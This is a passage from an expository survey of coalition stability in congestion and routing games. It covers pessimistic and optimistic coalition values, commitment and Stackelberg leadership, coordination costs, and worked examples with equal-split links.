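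For games in which each player also uses only one link, they propose computing the values themselves by going through the links one at a time. At each link, the coalition decides how many members to put there, the outsiders decide how many to add, and the calculation continues with the remaining players and links. But this lets the coalition see what the outsiders do on one link before it chooses the next, whereas the safety level requires it to commit to all its links first.

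The method can therefore give too high a value. Suppose a pair faces one outsider on three links with these rewards per user, and the reward is zero when all three players use the same link.

| | Link A | Link B | Link C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone user | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Each of two users | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The pair's best commitment is to A and C, which secures 6, because the outsider's most harmful reply is to join A. Suppose the link-by-link method starts with C and puts one member there. If the outsider joins her, the other member can have A to herself and get 10. If the outsider does not, the first member gets 6 and the other can get at least 4 by taking B. The method therefore returns 10, although the true safety level is 6. It correctly finds the outsiders' most harmful reply to a fixed choice by the coalition, but the proof does not show that the coalition's best choice is easy to find.

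Bachrach and colleagues also prove that the problem is hard for more general games. If strategies can contain several resources, it is NP-hard to compute even the grand coalition's value, which involves no outsiders. If players have different sets of strategies, it is coNP-hard to compute one player's safety level. In the proof, this player must use every resource. The outsiders hurt her most if as few of them as possible spoil the valuable resources, so that the rest can crowd another one. Finding the smallest group that can spoil the valuable resources is a well-known hard problem on networks.

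Requiring outsiders to play an equilibrium does not make the problem easy. In *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2018) study games in which each player uses one resource and different players may have access to different resources. They show that finding the equilibrium with the highest cost for a given player is NP-hard, even if costs never fall as load increases. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate that cost within a polynomial factor. In their construction, the player can use only one resource, and her worst equilibrium cost is either 4 or an arbitrarily small number, depending on whether a logical formula can be satisfied. With costs that never fall as load increases, a given player's worst equilibrium is easy to find if all players have access to the same resources.

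### Worst-case coalitions in routing

In *Coalitions in Routing Games*, Blocq and Orda (2013) study coalitions that expect the worst in games where users can split their traffic over several routes. The outsiders choose first and try to maximise the coalition's cost, and the coalition then makes its best reply. Blocq and Orda justify this assumption by arguing that communication networks may contain hackers, hostile competitors, or users who do not know how to minimise their own costs.

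They first consider bottleneck costs, where a user's cost is that of the worst link she uses. For example, a user might care about the weakest battery along a wireless route. Any flow that minimises the cost of the worst link in the whole network is then stable. The proof begins by showing that a coalition with more traffic can secure a cost at least as low as one with less. The grand coalition has the most traffic, and its cost is the network's minimum. So when a smaller coalition breaks away, at least one of its members has a cost no lower than that minimum. Her cost in the original flow was already no higher than the minimum, so she has no reason to join.

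Blocq and Orda prove that this result also holds if deviating users expect each outsider to minimise its own cost and any Nash equilibrium may follow. These flows are therefore stable even if the deviating users are not pessimistic about how the outsiders behave or which equilibrium the outsiders reach.

The results differ for additive costs such as total delay, which Blocq and Orda study on parallel links. Outsiders harm the coalition most by sending their traffic where a continuum of small selfish drivers would send it, on the links that are fastest once the coalition has replied. If the outsiders are such drivers, they cause this worst case by looking for the fastest route.

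With additive costs, the best flow for the whole network may not be stable. On the two roads from earlier, a trip takes 2 minutes per thousand vehicles on A, and 16 minutes plus 2 per thousand on B. Two haulage firms have 8,000 lorries each. Total travel time is lowest with 10,000 lorries on A, where each trip takes 20 minutes, and 6,000 on B, where each takes 28. If firm 1 supplies all 6,000 lorries on B and puts its other 2,000 on A, its trips average 26 minutes, while firm 2's average 20.

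If firm 1 breaks away, the worst firm 2 can do is keep all its lorries on A. Firm 1 then does best by splitting its lorries equally between the roads, and every trip takes 24 minutes. Firm 1 is therefore guaranteed to save an average of 2 minutes per trip, so it leaves the agreement. But if each firm puts 5,000 lorries on A and 3,000 on B, both average 23 minutes and neither can guarantee itself a shorter average by leaving. Blocq and Orda prove that on parallel links this proportional division of the best flow is always stable against coalitions that expect the worst.

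## What changes if the coalition can impose its favourite equilibrium?

A pair in the three-link game gets 14 in its worst equilibrium and 10 + 8 = 18 in its best, where it has links 1 and 2. A pair might expect 18 because it is optimistic or because it can make the third player settle for link 3. If pairs expect 18 for either reason, every partition of this game is unstable.

### Hope and power

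The optimistic value of a coalition C is the highest worth it can have over all partitions that contain it and all their equilibria:

optimistic value of C = max over partitions containing C of [ max over equilibria of that partition of (worth of C) ]

Under severe congestion, every equilibrium puts one player on each of the N best links, so a coalition of size k can get at most the k best links. In the three-link game, this gives a total payoff of 10 for one player, 18 for two and 24 for all three. Each group would get the same amount if nobody else used the links.

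Montero criticises optimistic coalitions, like pessimistic ones, for ignoring what the outsiders want. In the four-driver example, drivers 3 and 4 can hope to spend only 28 minutes in total. This requires drivers 1 and 2 to stay separate, although merging would save them 9 minutes.

All coalitions can be optimistic, so their hopes may conflict. The pair hopes for 18 and player 3 hopes for 10, but there is only 24 to share. Bully selection avoids this conflict by having the stronger or larger coalition hold to its favourite equilibrium while the others adapt. If we measure strength by size, the pair gets 18 and player 3 gets 6.

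| Expectation | Pair | Player 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Optimistic | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Bully selection | 18 | 6 | 24 |

Under bully selection, all the players' expectations can come true, but we need a reason why player 3 would give way. She would get 10 on link 1 if the pair left it to her, and that arrangement is also an equilibrium. The rule also can't select an equilibrium when all three players act alone, because none of them is larger than the others.

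In some games, the players prefer the same equilibrium. In the two-player game with private costs, for example, both prefer the equilibrium in which each has a cost of 1, so both can be right to be optimistic.

### From every partition stable to none

Suppose all three players cooperate and divide their 24, and each pair expects 18 from leaving. To keep every pair from leaving, the division must give each pair at least 18, or 54 across the three pairs. But each player belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' rewards add up to 2 × 24 = 48. At least one pair therefore gets 16 or less and blocks the grand coalition.

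The other partitions fail for a similar reason. The total is 24 in every equilibrium, so whenever one player gets more than 6, the other two together get less than 18. Those two can then gain by forming a pair, unless they are already one.

- If all three act alone, the player on link 1 gets 10. The other two get 14 between them, so they block.
- If there is already a pair, it gets at least 14, so one of its members gets at least 7. Her partner and the single player together get at most 17, so they block.

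Suppose players 1 and 2 have links 1 and 2 and take turns on them, so that each averages 9 while player 3 gets 6. Player 3 can invite player 1 to form a new pair and offer him link 1 three-quarters of the time. Player 1 would then average 9.5 and player 3 would average 8.5. But player 2 would be left with 6 and could make player 3 a similar offer. The players could go on replacing one pair with another forever.

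When new coalitions expected the worst equilibrium, every partition was stable. The links and rewards are the same in both cases, and only the equilibrium that a new coalition expects differs.

The result extends to any number of players N ≥ 3. Suppose congestion is severe and the worst of the N best links yields strictly less than the others. If all players but one form a coalition and get their favourite equilibrium, the excluded player gets that worst link. The coalition gains whenever the excluded player's current payoff is higher than what that link yields. In every partition, at least one player has such a payoff and could be excluded by a coalition that does not yet exist, so no partition is stable. The argument holds under both optimism and bully selection, because N − 1 players outnumber one. With only two players, acting alone remains stable, since the only new coalition they could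 form would have the same total to share.

### Commitment as a reason to give way

A player might give way because the other side has made it clear that it will not change its action. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, study a strategy called Bully for two-player repeated games. A player using Bully works out the opponent's best reply to each action available to the Bully player, then in every round plays the action that gives the Bully player the highest payoff after that reply.

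In the three-link game, a pair that follows this strategy commits to links 1 and 2. Player 3 would get 4 on link 1, 3.2 on link 2 and 6 on link 3, so she takes link 3 and the pair gets 18.

Littman and Stone tested Bully in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. The opponents were programs that used Q-learning, which estimates each action's payoff from experience. Over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, Bully averaged about 3.37. The learner chose at random in a tenth of the rounds, and Bully would get almost exactly this average if the learner swerved in all the others.

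When two copies of the simpler learner played each other, they averaged only 2.45, and their results varied widely between runs. Littman and Stone explain that the learners settled at random on one of the two equilibria in which one driver swerves. Bully's commitment removed this uncertainty by leading play to the equilibrium with the higher payoff for Bully.

Commitment can also help the side that adapts. In another of their games, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, and each prefers to match the other's choice. Two simple learners averaged 1.43 because they often settled on defecting. Against a learner, Bully always cooperated, the learner followed, and Bully averaged 2.85. Similarly, in the game with private costs, either player can bring about the equilibrium both prefer by committing to the resource that suits her.

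Bully is an example of Stackelberg leadership, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the followers respond after observing it. A leader can do better by committing than by choosing its favourite equilibrium. In the earlier highway example, drivers 1 and 2 spend a total of 45 minutes in every equilibrium after they merge. If they made a binding promise to keep both cars on road A, driver 3 would take the highway and their total would fall to 40 minutes, which is better than the pair's optimistic value.

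In the three-link game, the pair needs no binding promise once player 3 has moved to link 3, because links 1 and 2 are then its best choice. It only has to convince her that it will stay on those links until she moves.

### If both sides commit

Player 3 can use the same strategy. If she commits to link 1 and the pair adapts, she gets 10 and the pair gets 14. The argument from commitment therefore does not favour the larger coalition. The table gives the pair's reward first and player 3's second.

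| | Player 3 on link 1 | Player 3 on link 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair on links 1 and 2 | 12, 4 | 18, 6 |
| Pair on links 2 and 3 | 14, 10 | 10.4, 2.4 |

If both sides insist on link 1, the pair gets 12 and player 3 gets 4. Both would do better to give way, but each would rather the other did. (Unlike in chicken, it is also bad if both give way, since they then collide on link 3.)

Littman and Stone point out that two Bullies in chicken would both keep going and get 1 each. They conclude that a player facing an unknown opponent has no clear reason to choose one role over the other. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) describes the same problem in more recent learning algorithms that account for how their opponent learns. In chicken, some of these algorithms reach the disastrous outcome when they play against copies of themselves. A malicious opponent could therefore ruin such an algorithm's results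 by using the same algorithm.

With several leaders, a stable outcome may not exist. In *Multi-Leader Congestion Games with an Adversary*, Harks, Henle and colleagues study users who choose resources before an attacker strikes the most heavily loaded ones. They show that the game among the users can lack a pure equilibrium. The result does not carry over directly to coalitions, because the follower is an attacker rather than another user of the links. But it shows that Rosenthal's guarantee can fail once several players choose with a follower's reply in mind.

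A follower who expects to meet the leader again can also retaliate. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which a person and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whichever started closer had right of way. Participants earned more for crossing sooner, and each played 20 rounds.

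For 18 participants, the car always backed off to avoid a collision, and most of them discovered this and repeatedly forced it back. For the other 37, the car retaliated in the next round by driving slowly across the bridge, which limited the participant's pay to about 2 cents. In a simplified version of the game that Cooper and colleagues used to plan this response, a person earns 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by waiting. Forcing the car back therefore gained a participant about 2 cents in one round and lost them at least 8 in the next.

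Most people who bullied the retaliating car stopped after a few rounds. The car also honked, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of punishment from that of the horn, although some participants said afterwards that losing money had changed their behaviour. If a leader's success depends on followers who make the best of each round, that success may not last against followers who look further ahead.

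### A leader with several followers

When a leader has several followers, her commitment may not determine the outcome. Suppose three drivers choose between two identical roads, and the travel time on each road is 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it. The leader commits to road A. She spends 10 minutes if both followers take B and 20 if they split up. Both outcomes are equilibria among the followers, because a follower who shares a road spends 20 minutes and would still spend 20 if she switched. Without commitment, the leader would also spend either 10 or 20 minutes in equilibrium, so committing doesn't guarantee her a shorter trip.

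Castiglioni and colleagues distinguish two solutions for this situation. They assume that the followers reach a pure equilibrium among themselves after seeing the leader's commitment:

optimistic solution = min over commitments of [ min over followers' equilibria of (leader's cost) ]

pessimistic solution = min over commitments of [ max over followers' equilibria of (leader's cost) ]

With three drivers, the leader's trip takes 10 minutes in the optimistic solution and 20 in the pessimistic one. Randomising does not help, because if she might take either road, the followers' only equilibrium is to take different roads, and her trip takes 20 minutes whichever road she takes.

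A pessimistic leader can sometimes gain by randomising. Castiglioni and colleagues give an example with two resources and one follower, whose cost is always 1. The leader's cost is 1 if she is alone and 2 if she shares. If she commits to either resource, a follower who breaks ties against her will join her, so her cost is 2. If she tosses a coin to choose between the resources, the follower can join her only half the time, so her expected cost is 1.5.

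An optimistic solution always exists, but a pessimistic one may not. In another of their examples, the leader's expected cost falls towards 1 as she raises the probability of choosing the first resource towards one half. At exactly one half, the follower becomes indifferent, and under the pessimistic rule he makes the choice that gives the leader a cost of 2. She can bring her expected cost as close to 1 as she likes, but she has no optimal commitment.

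The same issue arises on a smaller scale for Littman and Stone's Bully strategy when its opponent has several equally good replies. They suggest that it is safest to assume the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for Bully, which makes Bully a pessimistic leader.

### How hard is it to lead well?

Castiglioni and colleagues also ask how hard it is to find a leader's best commitment in singleton games. Their answers are the same for optimistic and pessimistic leaders.

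| Resources open to the players | Costs as load rises | Leader commits to one resource | Leader may randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | Never fall | Easy | Easy |
| The same for everyone | May fall | Easy | Hard |
| Different | Never fall, or may fall | Hard | Hard |

"Easy" means solvable in polynomial time. The hard cases are NP-hard, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the leader's cost within a polynomial factor.

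In the easiest case, an optimistic leader loses nothing by committing to a single resource. The algorithm tries each resource in turn and then places the followers one by one, each on the resource with the lowest cost for her at that point. It breaks ties by choosing the resource that is best for an optimistic leader or worst for a pessimistic one. The proof that a pessimistic leader need not randomise requires the followers' costs to rise strictly with load. The coin-toss example, where the follower's cost is constant, shows why this condition is needed.

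When players have access to different resources, finding a single player's best equilibrium is NP-hard, as is finding her worst. The leader's problem is therefore hard even when she can use only one resource, and a coalition's optimistic value can also be hard to compute.

Marchesi, Castiglioni and Gatti (2019), in *Leadership in Congestion Games*, extend the analysis for optimistic leaders. They prove that finding the leader's best commitment becomes hard once strategies contain two resources, even if all players have the same strategies, costs never fall with load and the leader does not randomise. It stays hard if only the followers' strategies contain two resources. But if each follower uses one resource, all followers choose from the same resources, and only the leader's strategies are larger, her best commitment to a single strategy is easy to find.

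This last case is the closest to a coalition that leads single players, since the coalition also occupies several links at once. The algorithm tries every strategy the leader has. A coalition of 10 that puts each member on a different link out of 20 has 184,756 sets of links to choose from, so trying them all soon becomes impractical for larger groups. Under severe congestion, a coalition that can commit doesn't need to search, because it takes the best links.

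Marchesi and colleagues also consider singleton games in which the followers fall into a few classes, each with its own set of available resources. For a fixed number of classes, an algorithm finds the leader's best commitment to a single resource in polynomial time. If the leader may randomise, the problem is NP-hard with only four classes, even when costs never fall as load rises.

In both papers, the leader minimises her own cost. Marchesi and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which the leader is an authority that tries to improve the outcome for everyone. Castiglioni and colleagues suggest that their model suits systems with priority users, who choose before the others. Priority is a better reason for others to give way than an announcement, because the followers cannot commit first.

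### Who can hold out longer?

Sultana and Kavitha give another reason for giving way, in draft passages that they left out of the published text but that remain in their paper's arXiv source files. They start from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal equilibrium, which players expect because something makes it stand out. Their candidate is the equilibrium in which the largest coalition has the best links, the next largest has the next best, and so on. They argue that a larger coalition can better endure a fight over the best links.

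Suppose the pair holds links 1 and 2, and player 3 insists on link 1. The pair gets 4 + 8 = 12 but could get 14 by moving to links 2 and 3. Player 3 gets 4 but could get 6 by moving to link 3. Each side therefore loses 2 in every time slot by refusing to give way. The pair's loss is 1 per member, while player 3 bears the full 2 alone.

The calculation works for coalitions of any two sizes under severe congestion. Let the sizes be l1 and l2, with l1 at least as large as l2, and number the links that the two coalitions occupy from best to worst. If both insist on the best links, the smaller coalition puts its members on links 1 to l2, where the larger coalition also has players. Links l1 + 1 to l1 + l2 are empty. Either side could end the fight by moving l2 players from the shared links to the empty ones, so both lose the same total:

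total loss of each side = (what links l1 + 1 to l1 + l2 pay a lone user) − (what links 1 to l2 pay each of two users)

Dividing by the number of members gives the ratio of the losses per head:

(smaller coalition's loss per head) / (larger coalition's loss per head) = l1 / l2

Suppose five links give a lone user payoffs of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and give each of two users 40 per cent as much. If a coalition of three and a coalition of two both insist on the best links, they share the top two. Each coalition's two members on those links get 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 in total, but would get 7 + 6 = 13 if they moved to the empty links. Each coalition therefore loses 5.4 by not moving, which is 1.8 per member for the coalition of three and 2.7 for the coalition of two.

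Whether losses per head decide the fight depends on what makes a player give up. Suppose each player can bear a total loss of 10. Player 3 in the three-link game then has to give up after five slots, while the pair can last for ten. If she foresees this, she has no reason to start the fight, and the pair gets its favourite equilibrium without a fight. But if player 3 alone can bear a loss of 30, she can last for 15 slots, and the pair has to give way first even though it is the larger side.

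If neither side has such a limit, the larger coalition has no advantage in this calculation. Winning rather than giving way raises the pair's reward from 14 to 18 and player 3's from 6 to 10, so each side gains 4. Player 3 loses twice as much per head as the pair during the fight, but she also gains twice as much per head if she wins. Each side therefore loses half as much in each slot of fighting as it gains in each later slot by winning. In the five-link example, each side loses 5.4 per slot of fighting and gains 6 per later slot if it wins. In general, the two coalitions' rewards have a fixed sum once the fight is over, so one side's gain from winning equals the other's loss.

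The argument also assumes that a coalition shares its losses. When player 3 insists on link 1, the pair's member on that link gets only 4, while her partner still gets 8 on link 2. If the pair take turns on the two links, each averages 6 instead of the 7 they would average after giving way. If they do not take turns, the member on link 1 would be better off leaving her partner and taking link 3 for 6.

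In the drafts, the focal equilibrium determines what existing coalitions get, but the test for whether a new coalition blocks is still pessimistic. With free coordination, every partition therefore remains stable under severe congestion. Every partition becomes unstable only if new coalitions also expect to impose their favourite equilibrium.

Coalitions of equal size have the same losses per head, so endurance does not determine which of them gets the better links. If five players split into two pairs and a single player, the rule gives the single player the worst of the five links, but either pair could get the best two.

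## When do coalitions hold together if links can be shared and coordination is costly?

In the three-link game, coordination was free and nobody gained by sharing a link, so every partition was stable when coalitions expected the worst. We now keep this pessimistic rule but add a cost of coordination, and then let players gain by sharing links.

### A cost for each extra member

Sultana and Kavitha assume that one member of each coalition communicates with all the others, at a cost of b per member contacted. A coalition of k players therefore has a coordination cost of (k − 1) × b, which is zero for a player on her own. Since this cost is the same whichever links the coalition uses, it changes only what players gain by joining or leaving a coalition, not the equilibria of any partition.

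In the three-link game, the grand coalition earns 24 − 2b, or 8 − 2b/3 per player. A player who leaves can count on 6, so she stays only if b is at most 3. Two players who leave together can count on 14 − b. If they stay, they get 16 − 4b/3 between them, which is less than 14 − b only when b is above 6. The grand coalition is therefore stable for b up to 3.

When a pair faces a single player and the pair's links yield W in total, each member gets (W − b)/2 after the coordination cost b. A member can guarantee herself 6 by acting alone, so the pair holds together only if b is at most W − 12.

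| Arrangement | Stable when b is |
|---|---|
| All three together | at most 3 |
| A pair on links 1 and 2 (W = 18) | at most 6 |
| A pair on links 1 and 3 (W = 16) | at most 4 |
| A pair on links 2 and 3 (W = 14) | at most 2 |
| All three alone | any amount |

The threshold depends on the equilibrium as well as the partition. At a coordination cost of 5, a pair with the two best links stays together, but a pair with the two worst breaks up. A partition counts as stable if it has at least one stable equilibrium, so the partition into a pair and a single player is stable up to a cost of 6.

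The pair stays together only because its members are pessimistic about what they would get after leaving. Coordination does not increase the total of 24, and at b = 5 the pair loses 5 to coordination in every time slot to avoid the risk of link 3. If a member thought she was equally likely to get any of the three links after leaving, she would expect 8. Even a pair on links 1 and 2 would then break up if b exceeded 2, and the grand coalition would break up at any positive cost.

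Under severe congestion, for any number of players, a single player is the first to leave the grand coalition. She can count on getting the worst of the N best links, so she leaves when b exceeds the average reward of the other N − 1 links minus the reward of that worst link. In the three-link game, this threshold is 9 − 6 = 3.

### Why the stable costs form an interval

Take any partition in a given equilibrium. Coalition i has l_i members and earns W_i before coordination costs, which it divides equally. A new coalition C recruits q_i members from coalition i, and V(C) is its pessimistic value when coordination is free. Then:

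what the recruits get now = Σ (q_i / l_i) × [W_i − (l_i − 1) × b]

what C can count on = V(C) − (|C| − 1) × b

The q_i add up to |C|, so most of the cost terms cancel when we subtract the second line from the first. C does not block if

[Σ (q_i / l_i) × W_i − V(C)] + [Σ (q_i / l_i) − 1] × b ≥ 0

The first bracket is what the recruits would give up by forming C if coordination were free. The second determines how the coordination cost b affects the comparison. If one member leaves a pair, the second bracket is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so a higher cost makes leaving more attractive and the condition sets an upper limit on b. If two whole coalitions merge, the second bracket is 2 − 1 = 1, so a higher cost discourages the merger and the condition sets a lower limit on b. If two players leave separate pairs to form a new one, the second bracket is zero and the cost has no effect.

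A partition in a given equilibrium is stable when all these conditions hold at once. The costs that satisfy them form a single interval, which may be empty and may start above zero. Two partitions are simpler:

- Players can only leave the grand coalition, never merge with anyone. If it is unstable when coordination is free, it is therefore unstable at every cost. Otherwise it is stable up to some threshold.
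- Players who are all alone can only merge, so this partition is stable at every cost above some threshold.

When coordination costs are high enough, the only stable partition is the one in which everybody is alone, because every other partition contains a coalition that its members will leave. Sultana and Kavitha prove this, although their introduction describes a case in which no partition is stable at very high costs.

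Under severe congestion, the interval of coordination costs over which coalitions are stable always starts at zero, because no new coalition would gain from forming even if coordination were free. The interval can start above zero only if some new coalition would gain from forming when the coordination cost is low, which can happen when links are worth sharing.

### Links that divide their reward equally

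Suppose each link has a fixed reward that its users split equally, so a link worth 0.6 gives one user 0.6 or two users 0.3 each. There are N players and N links, worth μ1 ≥ μ2 ≥ … ≥ μN, with an average of μ̄. Sharing now makes sense whenever half of the best link is worth more than the whole of the worst. Sultana and Kavitha prove three results for these links:

- If μN < μ1/2 < μ̄ − μN, the grand coalition is unstable at every coordination cost.
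- If μ1/2 > μk and coordination is free, the grand coalition blocks every partition with k or more coalitions.
- If μk/2 > μN and coordination is free, the grand coalition blocks every partition with more than N − k coalitions.

The last two results hold because the grand coalition can put each player on a different link and collect every reward. If players share a link in an equilibrium, some other link is empty and its reward is lost, so the grand coalition can offer everybody more.

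It remains to show that some players share a link in every equilibrium of these partitions. Suppose there are at least k coalitions and all players are on different links. No coalition can have more than N − k + 1 members, so none can hold both link 1 and all the links from k to N. Therefore some coalition without link 1 has a member on one of the links from k to N. That member would do better by sharing link 1, so this is not an equilibrium. The proof of the last result is similar, but uses a player on link N who would rather share one of the k best links.

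If the best link is worth more than twice the second best, the grand coalition blocks every other partition. This alone does not prove that the grand coalition is stable, but we can check particular cases. Suppose five links are worth 1.5, 0.52, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.1. Together, five players earn 3.07, or 0.614 each.

| Players who leave | Their present total | Their total in one possible equilibrium |
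|---|---|---|
| One | 0.614 | 0.5 |
| Two | 1.228 | 1.02 |
| Three | 1.842 | 1.52 |
| Four | 2.456 | 2.22 |

A group that expects the worst can count on no more than the value in the last column, so no group leaves the grand coalition. The players outside the grand coalition crowd onto link 1, and anyone who leaves has to compete for that link.

### Every equilibrium the deviators might face

To prove that the grand coalition is unstable when μN < μ1/2 < μ̄ − μN, Sultana and Kavitha consider a deviation by every player except the one with the largest payoff. That player gets at least the average μ̄, so the other N − 1 get at most T − μ̄, where T is the sum of μ over all N links. The deviation can lead to only one partition, in which the N − 1 players form one coalition and the excluded player is alone. But the excluded player might end up on any link, and a pessimistic coalition leaves only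 if it gains in every equilibrium.

**She is on link 1.** The coalition can put one member on link 1 too and the others on links 2 to N − 1, for a total of μ1/2 + μ2 + … + μ(N−1) = T − μ1/2 − μN. Its best reply gives it at least this much, so its total rises by at least μ̄ − μ1/2 − μN, which is positive by assumption.

**She is on another link, a.** She cannot be on link N, because she would do better to share link 1. She also cannot be sharing link a with a coalition member, because half of link 1 is worth more than half of link a. (If the two links are worth the same, the first case applies.) She therefore has link a to herself and the coalition has all the others, for a total of T − μa. The coalition member on link N could have shared link a instead, so μN must be at least μa/2, and μa is at most 2μN. The coalition therefore gains at least μ̄ − 2μN, which is also positive, because μN is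 less than μ̄ − μN.

The coalition therefore gains in every equilibrium. A coordination cost strengthens its reason to leave, because it no longer incurs that cost for the excluded member.

### Five players who never settle

Suppose five links are worth 0.6, 0.52, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.1. The grand coalition earns 2.17, an average of 0.434. Half of the best link is 0.3, which lies between 0.1 and 0.434 − 0.1 = 0.334, so the grand coalition is unstable. However it divides its reward, there are four players who together get at most four-fifths of 2.17, or 1.736.

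If four players leave, the fifth takes link 1. The coalition puts one member on each of links 1 to 4 and gets 0.3 + 0.52 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 1.77. It does not use link 5, because a member there would get only 0.1, less than the 0.3 from sharing link 1. A second member on link 1 would raise the coalition's payoff there by only 0.1, so links 2 to 4 are better for the others. The fifth player also gets 0.3 and would get at most 0.26 on any other link.

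Any other equilibrium differs only in which coalition member uses which link. If the fifth player were on link 2, 3 or 4, a coalition member would join her, and she would then move to link 1. The four players can therefore expect 1.77 whether they are pessimistic or optimistic.

Since 1.77 is more than 1.736, they leave. But link 5 is now empty, so all five players earn only 2.07 between them. They can gain 0.1 by reuniting.

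| Stage | Each of the four | The fifth player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five together, equal division | 0.434 | 0.434 | 2.17 |
| Four leave the fifth behind | 0.4425 | 0.3 | 2.07 |
| All five reunite and divide the gain equally | 0.4625 | 0.32 | 2.17 |

In the last row, four players have 0.4625 each and the fifth has 0.32. The fifth player and any three of the others have 3 × 0.4625 + 0.32 = 1.7075 in total. They can get 1.77 by excluding the remaining player, so the cycle starts again with a different player left out. No division of the 2.17 prevents this, because the four smallest shares always total at most 1.736.

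When coordination is free, all other partitions are unstable too. Half of link 4 is worth 0.225, more than the whole of link 5, so by the third result above the grand coalition blocks every partition with more than one coalition. With a coordination cost, four players still want to leave the grand coalition, but reuniting is worthwhile only if b is below 0.1, because the fifth player's return adds 0.1 to the total and costs b.

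The players in this cycle compare only their present reward with what they can count on next. If the four foresaw the whole cycle, they might not leave. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) gives a three-player example that also has no stable partition. Whichever pair forms, the excluded player and one member of the pair prefer to form a different pair. The paper's conditions for stability require players to agree on which few partitions are best, but in the five-player game each player wants someone else to be left out.

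The rules for forming coalitions can decide whether players settle. An earlier paper, *Coalition Formation in Constant Sum Queueing Games* (Singhal, Kavitha and Nair, 2021), studies service providers who pool their servers and compete for a fixed number of customers. It uses the same pessimistic rule, but customers divide in exactly one way for each partition, so only the partition is uncertain. A larger coalition attracts more customers per server. The grand coalition is usually unstable because it has no rivals to take customers from, and the stable partitions have two coalitions.

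Singhal and colleagues also let providers merge and split at random whenever a new coalition expects to gain. If a group considering a split estimates its current income from its share of the coalition's servers, the process reaches a stable partition, under a condition that held in all their simulations. If any group may form and knows exactly what its members earn, their preliminary results suggest that the process can keep moving between several partitions. The cycle in the five-player game would persist even if players could only merge and split, because it consists of one split followed by one merger.

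### Which partitions survive at which cost?

Sultana and Kavitha computed the stable costs for five players and two sets of equal-split links. In the first set, links 2 to 5 are worth 0.52, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.3. In the second, link 5 is worth 0.1. They tried seven values for the best link in each set, from 0.55 to 2.5 in the first and from 0.55 to 3 in the second.

The table applies the stability condition to two examples. The first has the lowest value tested in the first set, where congestion is severe because half of 0.55 is less than 0.3. The second is the game with the cycle, whose value lies between the two lowest tested in the second set. Each range includes every cost at which at least one equilibrium of the partition is stable.

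| Coalition sizes | Links 0.55, 0.52, 0.5, 0.45, 0.3 | Links 0.6, 0.52, 0.5, 0.45, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 0.205 | never |
| 4, 1 | 0 to 0.273 | only 0.19 |
| 3, 2 | 0 to 0.25 | never |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0 to 0.335 | 0.15 to 0.285 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.22 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0 to 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 and above | 0.15 and above |

In the second example, no partition is stable at costs below 0.13. This agrees with Sultana and Kavitha's finding that, for the two lowest values in their second set, no partition is stable until the cost exceeds 0.1.

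A higher coordination cost can create stability by preventing mergers. When all five players in the second example act alone, two of them share link 1 and get 0.3 each. As a pair, they would use different links and could count on 0.3 + 0.45 − b, where b is the coordination cost. This is more than their current total of 0.6 only if b is below 0.15, so a higher cost keeps them from merging.

With four players against one, the interval shrinks to a single point, b = 0.19. If b is lower, each coalition member gets more than the 0.3 that the fifth player gets, so three members can replace the fourth with the fifth player, who will join for less. If b is higher, each member gets less than 0.3 and would rather leave.

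Here too, the range over which a coalition is stable depends on the equilibrium. A pair that is the only coalition is stable from 0.15 to 0.42 in the equilibrium where it has links 2 and 3 to itself, but only from 0.13 to 0.22 where it has link 2 and a share of link 1. It is never stable where it has link 4 and a share of link 1.

As the best link improves, most partitions become unstable at every coordination cost. In the first set, once the best link is worth 1.5 or more, only the grand coalition is stable when coordination is free. The change is not always gradual. For example, a trio with two single players is unstable at every coordination cost when the best link is worth 0.95.

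Sultana and Kavitha also observe that partitions with only one coalition of two or more players seem to be stable in more cases than partitions with several. This is a tendency in their examples rather than a theorem, and the first column of the table contains an exception. The partition into two pairs and a single player is stable up to a cost of 0.40, while the partition into a trio and two single players is stable only up to 0.335.

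These results are for five identical players and two sets of links, with one rule for sharing rewards. Sultana and Kavitha describe the cases where the grand coalition fails as more realistic, but they give no measurements of real links to support this.

### When there is no pure equilibrium to expect

Coalitions can leave a game without a pure equilibrium, and Sultana and Kavitha do not consider equal-split games where this happens. According to *Resource Competition on Integral Polymatroids* (2014), Rosenthal gave an example in which players each control several units and no pure equilibrium exists. Dunkel and Schulz later proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game with such players has a pure equilibrium.

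Equal-split links also fall outside the guarantee for singleton games in which each extra user adds at least as much to the cost as the one before. On a link worth 1, the second user lowers each user's reward by 1/2, but the third lowers it by only 1/6. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2026) credits a version of that guarantee to Tran-Thanh and colleagues.

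The game with the cycle has a pure equilibrium in every partition. When all five players act alone, two share link 1 in equilibrium and the others use links 2 to 4. In any partition other than the grand coalition, we can assign the players to these places so that no two members of a coalition share a link. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky prove that such an arrangement remains an equilibrium after coalitions form. The grand coalition has no opponents, so its best arrangement is an equilibrium.

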